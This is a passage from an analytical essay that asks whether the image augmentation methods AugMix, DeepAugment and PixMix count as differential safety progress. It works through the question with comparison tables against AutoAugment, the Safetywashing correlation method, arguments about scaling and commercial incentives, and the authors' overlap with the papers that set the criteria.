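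Other definitions are broader. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes accidents in machine learning as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design. A self-driving car that misreads a sign in fog fits this description, even if fixing the problem also makes the car more capable. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare events. Its agenda includes robustness, calibration and anomaly detection, and lists new data augmentation techniques as one direction for robustness. The three methods qualify under this agenda because of their subject alone, whereas the 2022 criterion also requires evidence about capabilities.

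### PixMix compared with AutoAugment

Hendrycks and colleagues write in the PixMix paper's broader impacts statement that the method "differentially improves safety metrics". AutoAugment is a good test of this claim because its designers searched for the image operations that gave the highest accuracy. If AutoAugment improves a safety metric as much as PixMix does, that improvement does not require a method designed for safety.

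The table gives each method's improvement over the baseline for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, calculated from the paper's results. The figures are relative reductions in error, except in the last row. For example, PixMix lowers clean error from 23.9% to 22.6%, a 5.4% reduction.

| Measure | PixMix | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet-C mCE | 15.9% | 5.6% |
| ImageNet-C-bar error | 27.4% | 4.9% |
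| ImageNet-R error | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Flip rate on ImageNet-P | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| Calibration error, clean images | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Calibration error, ImageNet-C | 47.5% | 33.3% |
| Calibration error, ImageNet-R | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Anomaly detection, AUROC | +6.0 points | +4.7 points |

PixMix's advantage is largest on corruptions. It reduces the mCE almost three times as much as AutoAugment does, although AutoAugment gives slightly better clean accuracy. The gap is even wider on ImageNet-C-bar, but several of that test's corruptions overlay patterns on the photograph, much as PixMix does in training.

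AutoAugment achieves 70% of PixMix's improvement in calibration on ImageNet-C, 78% of its improvement in anomaly detection and all of its improvement in calibration on clean images. Most of these gains therefore don't depend on fractals or on a pipeline designed for safety. Some may not depend on augmentation either, since the baseline probably didn't receive the 90 epochs of fine-tuning that both augmented networks did. Extra training could account for part of the gains that the two methods share, but not for the difference between them.

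Comparing networks with equal clean accuracy gives a more direct test. On ImageNet, Cutout and PixMix both have a clean error of 22.6%, but PixMix has an mCE of 65.8%, compared with 76.9% for Cutout. Two similar comparisons are possible on CIFAR-100, where CutMix matches the clean error of standard PixMix, and AutoAugment matches that of a PixMix version that mixes in real photographs from the web.

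| Training method | Clean error | CIFAR-100-C error | Calibration error, corrupted images | Anomaly AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 20.3% | 51.5% | 29.3% | 74.4% |
| PixMix | 20.3% | 30.5% | 8.1% | 89.3% |
| AutoAugment | 19.6% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 80.4% |
| PixMix with real photographs | 19.6% | 34.5% | 12.9% | 86.2% |

In both pairs, PixMix does much better on every safety measure at the same clean accuracy. The claim of differential improvement is therefore stronger on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, where AutoAugment comes close to PixMix on calibration and anomaly detection.

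### What a larger network would have gained

The 2022 criterion also requires an estimate of how much safety would have improved by default. The effect of using a larger network gives a rough estimate. In the DeepAugment paper, replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 lowers clean error by 2.2 points and mCE by 7.4, or about 3.4 points of mCE per point of clean error. At that rate, PixMix's 1.3-point reduction in clean error would come with an mCE reduction of about 4.4 points, but PixMix lowers mCE by 12.4 points.

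The next table repeats this calculation for other methods, each compared with the baseline in its own paper. The calculation follows the same idea as effective robustness, with mCE in place of accuracy. All figures are in percentage points, and "no loss" again means AugMix without its consistency loss.

| Method | Fall in clean error | Expected fall in mCE | Actual fall in mCE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
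| Cutout | 1.3 | 4.4 | 1.3 | −3.1 |
| AutoAugment | 1.5 | 5.0 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| AugMix, no loss | 1.1 | 3.7 | 7.2 | +3.5 |
| PixMix | 1.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | +8.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet (SIN) | −1.5 | −5.0 | 7.3 | +12.3 |
| DeepAugment | 0.6 | 2.0 | 16.3 | +14.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | −0.3 | −1.0 | 23.1 | +24.1 |

AutoAugment's robustness is almost exactly what its clean accuracy predicts. The robustness methods are all more robust than their clean accuracy predicts, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix has the largest margin. On ResNet-50 that combination slightly raises clean error, so by this measure it has no capabilities externality. On the larger ResNeXt-101, however, it lowers clean error by 0.6 points.

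A line through two networks is a crude estimate of the default. The differences may also come partly from training images that happen to resemble the test corruptions, and that benefit would not carry over to other conditions. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 24 points, but the smaller differences are less certain.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". A literal ratio works badly for these methods because it is very sensitive when clean error barely changes. PixMix's relative reduction in mCE is about three times its relative reduction in clean error. For EDSR, one of DeepAugment's two networks, the ratio is almost ten, mainly because clean error falls by only 0.4 points. ANT, which trains on adversarially chosen noise, cuts mCE by 14% without changing clean error, so its ratio is undefined. Reporting the two changes side by side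 avoids this problem.

The evidence for differential improvement is strongest for corruptions, but *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* does not list corruption robustness among its twelve concrete research problems. The paper concerns existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, and the only robustness problem it lists is resistance to adversaries. PixMix lowers adversarial error on CIFAR-100 by only about four points. The list does include anomaly detection and calibrated uncertainty, but AutoAugment comes closest to PixMix in those areas.

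### Measuring correlation with capabilities

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from individual methods to benchmarks. The paper uses its title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. This is easy to do with a benchmark on which more capable models always score better, because a developer can raise the safety score just by training a larger model.

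Their method first gives each language model a capabilities score:

1. Collect the scores of $m$ models on $b$ ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, in a matrix $B$.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because of its units.
3. Find the first principal component, $\mathrm{PC}_1$, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most.
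4. Compute each model's score as

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

If there are only two benchmarks and they rise and fall together, the first principal component gives each a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. A model that is 1.2 standard deviations above average on one benchmark and 0.8 on the other scores (1.2 + 0.8) × 0.71, or about 1.4. Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks, and the first component captured 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

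Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. This correlation uses only the models' ranks, so it equals 100% if both scores put the models in the same order. They treat values below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores on two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT.

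For vision models, ImageNet accuracy serves as the capabilities score. The calibration results depend almost entirely on the choice of metric:

| Models | Correlation of accuracy with Brier score | Correlation of accuracy with RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Chat language models | 95.5% | 20.1% |
| Base language models | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| Vision models | 98.5% | 15.2% |

Ren and colleagues reversed the sign of metrics where lower is better, so a positive correlation means more accurate models score better. They attribute the gap between the columns to the refinement part of the Brier score, which shrinks as accuracy rises. Their results changed little with temperature tuning or on other language datasets. The main text gives the number of vision models in this test as 44, but the appendix lists 27, including ResNet-50s trained with AugMix and with DeepAugment.

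AugMix and PixMix both report RMS calibration error, which correlated only weakly with accuracy across the vision models. This supports counting them as safety research. AugMix's 1.5-point gain in clean accuracy on ResNet-50 is unlikely to fully explain the improvement in calibration.

The study covers less of the evidence on robustness. Its main vision experiments include ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified (correlation 97.9%), and small adversarial pixel changes tested on adversarially trained networks (correlation −41.8%). They do not include ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. Ren and colleagues also left out anomaly detection because they saw no well-established benchmarks for it.

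### Correlations and single methods

A correlation across many models does not determine what one training method can do. Suppose ten models have the same ranking on clean accuracy and on robustness, which gives a correlation of 100%. A researcher retrains the model in sixth place with a new method that leaves its accuracy unchanged but makes it the most robust of the ten. The five models that were more robust each drop by one place. With $d_i$ as the difference between a model's two ranks, the new correlation is

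$$1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(5^2 + 5 \times 1^2)}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.82$$

The benchmark still looks like a measure of general capability, because the two correlate as strongly as the SAT and the ACT. Yet the method raised the benchmark score without raising general capability. If the sample had a hundred models instead of ten, one such exception would barely change the correlation.

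Corruption robustness appears to depend only partly on clean accuracy. In the original ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich attributed most earlier gains to better accuracy, but PixMix and Cutout differ by 11 points of mCE at the same clean error.

RMS calibration error has little correlation with accuracy across models, but AutoAugment, which optimizes only for accuracy, cuts it by a third on ImageNet-C. A low correlation therefore means that capability work does not reliably improve a metric, though some of it still can. Researchers who want to show differential progress need results for their own method at a fixed level of accuracy, in addition to the benchmark's correlation.

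Metrics can also control for capabilities, and Ren and colleagues note that early work on corruption robustness proposed metrics that did, but that later work drifted away from them. One such metric is the original benchmark's Relative mCE, which subtracts clean error before comparing a network with AlexNet. The PixMix paper does not report it, but the published figures allow an estimate for single corruptions. On Gaussian noise, the relative corruption error falls from about 100% for the baseline to 90% with AutoAugment and 54% with PixMix. On brightness, it falls from 86% to about 67% with AutoAugment and 70% with PixMix, so AutoAugment, the accuracy method, does at least as well there.

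### The argument that robustness is a general capability

Some people would reject the distinction between robustness and capability altogether, because accuracy on corrupted images is simply accuracy on more inputs. If a share $q$ of the images that a system encounters are corrupted, its overall error is

$$(1-q)\,e_{\text{clean}} + q\,e_{\text{corrupted}}$$

On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment has an error of 3.9% on clean images and 22.2% on corrupted ones, while PixMix has 4.2% and 9.5%. If one image in ten is corrupted, the overall error is 5.7% with AutoAugment and 4.7% with PixMix. The two methods have the same overall error when about 2.3% of images are corrupted. Above that share, a company that cared only about accuracy would choose PixMix. The distinction here between the "safety" method and the "accuracy" method depends mainly on how many corrupted images the standard test contains.

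*Safetywashing* includes a version of this argument about adversarial robustness. The argument is that autonomous vehicles are not widely deployed because they are not robust enough, so making them more robust makes them more capable, and that better generalization is the essence of intelligence. Hendrycks wrote the paper's lists of arguments for and against each research area, and he labels the arguments on both sides "dubious". Ren and colleagues contend that such reasoning predicts measurements poorly. For example, ImageNet-A and small pixel attacks both count as tests of adversarial robustness, but performance on ImageNet-A has a correlation of nearly 100% with accuracy, while robustness to small pixel attacks has a negative correlation.

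This reply only partly answers the objection. A measured correlation can show whether existing models with higher clean accuracy also tend to be more robust, but not whether accuracy on foggy photographs should count as a capability. That depends on which tests go into the capabilities score. If the score included ImageNet-C, PixMix's main achievement would be a capability gain by definition.

The boundary between safety research and general model improvement looks uncertain under Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire, which asks researchers whether their work advances general goals such as classification. In a completed example for adversarial training, Hendrycks and Mazeika leave that box empty and note that the method reduces clean accuracy. PixMix and AugMix usually raise clean accuracy, so leaving the box empty would be harder to justify for these methods. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that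 no single answer is decisive.

The PixMix paper also cites evidence that, for leading models, data augmentation can improve clean accuracy about as much as making the model ten times larger. Research on new augmentations could therefore have a larger side effect on general capabilities than one method's accuracy figures suggest, because other researchers can reuse the ideas.

The measured externality of these three methods is small. PixMix's gain of 1.3 points on ImageNet is less than the gain from switching from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152. An improvement of that size in a 50-layer image classifier seems unlikely to bring forward any of the dangers that concern Hendrycks and Mazeika.

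### Whether scaling solves the problem

Even if an improvement is differential today, it may become unnecessary as models grow. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus more on problems that will persist or get worse with scale, and less on those that larger models are likely to solve anyway.

Corruption robustness does poorly on this test, since the leading results on ImageNet-C now come from large pretrained models such as DINOv3. Companies build such models mainly because they are useful for many tasks, and the better scores on corrupted images are a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika give pretraining as an example of capability work that also improves robustness and monitoring.

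Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests of everyday image changes showed that scale has not entirely removed the problem. Web-scale training data also contains images similar to those in ImageNet-C, so high scores on that benchmark could exaggerate how much scaling helps with corruptions new to the model.

Anomaly detection seems a better candidate for separate research. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that ordinary ImageNet models tend to detect anomalies better as they become more accurate, but that some methods improve detection without increasing accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy and detection nearly disappears above the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy. Developers therefore can't rely on better training recipes to improve detection, which makes work aimed at it more valuable.

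### Commercial incentives and rare events

Developers have commercial reasons to want robust models. A carmaker loses money if its cars stop in the rain, and a photo service loses customers if it can't recognize blurred faces. If companies would do this research anyway, calling it safety research could divert money and people from problems that the market neglects.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in their 2021 agenda that incentives make systems only "partly robust", because companies prepare for conditions they have already met, while the worst accidents come from events outside that experience. Their examples include the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions, and stop signs that a vehicle should ignore, such as one printed on a shirt. Competition can also push companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, two of which crashed,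 killing 346 people.

This is a good argument for research on rare events, but it applies poorly to AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix. Fog, motion blur and JPEG compression are everyday conditions that a company would expect its customers to encounter. The 2021 agenda itself recommends that new benchmarks favor "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy over "mild" ones, including shifts that are hard even for people. The augmentations helped little or not at all on the less familiar shifts in the earlier experiments, such as shops in another country or objects in strange settings.

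The levels of reliability are also far apart. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in nines. A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. On CIFAR-10-C, PixMix raises accuracy from 73.6% to 90.5%, or from about 0.6 nines to 1.0. That is a large improvement for a change in training images, but a system that must survive once-in-a-century events would need many more nines. The test does not include such events anyway.

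PixMix's perfect detection of random noise is relevant to safety. The 2021 agenda cites the failure to flag unseen random noise as a sign of how weak anomaly detectors for large images still are. Noise is a poor stand-in for unfamiliar objects, but a detector that misses it is unlikely to be reliable in other unforeseen situations.

Avoiding capabilities externalities can also conflict with getting a method adopted. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider it a drawback if a method greatly reduces capabilities or economic value, because competition will then discourage its use. Their example is adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy and which most real-world image classifiers do not use. PixMix, by contrast, slightly improves accuracy and adds little computation. The accuracy gain makes it harder to classify PixMix as pure safety research, but it also makes companies more likely to use it.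 The benefit of easier adoption probably outweighs such a small externality.

### Shared authorship

Hendrycks is the first author of all three augmentation papers and a co-author of both papers that supply the criteria. Mazeika worked on PixMix and both criteria papers, and Steven Basart worked on DeepAugment and *Safetywashing*. According to the contribution statement in *Safetywashing*, Hendrycks had the idea for the paper and made all major decisions about its framing.

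*Safetywashing* cites the AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix papers as examples of differential progress that improved robustness "without necessarily increasing general upstream capabilities". It offers no analysis of the three methods to support this claim. The wording is also generous, since each method, used alone, raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet in its original paper.

Ren and colleagues warn of "safety by association", in which people treat research as relevant to safety because well-known safety researchers produced it. They say such work would often look like an ordinary capabilities paper if it were reframed and had different authors. AugMix comes close to this description. Ekin Cubuk and Barret Zoph, who co-wrote it, had earlier helped to create AutoAugment, and AugMix reuses operations from that method. Its title refers to robustness and uncertainty, whereas the PixMix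 paper two years later calls much the same set of tests "safety measures".

The reasons given for calling the same work safety research can also vary with the audience. In a post from the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Hendrycks and his co-author explain that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post presents many of the same research areas as ways to reduce that risk.

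The same small group chose the methods, the measures that count as safety and the standard for judging progress on them, so the label "safety research" is less convincing than if independent researchers had applied it. Shared authorship does not make the criteria wrong, though. Anyone can repeat the comparison with AutoAugment from the published tables, and it counts against part of PixMix's claim.
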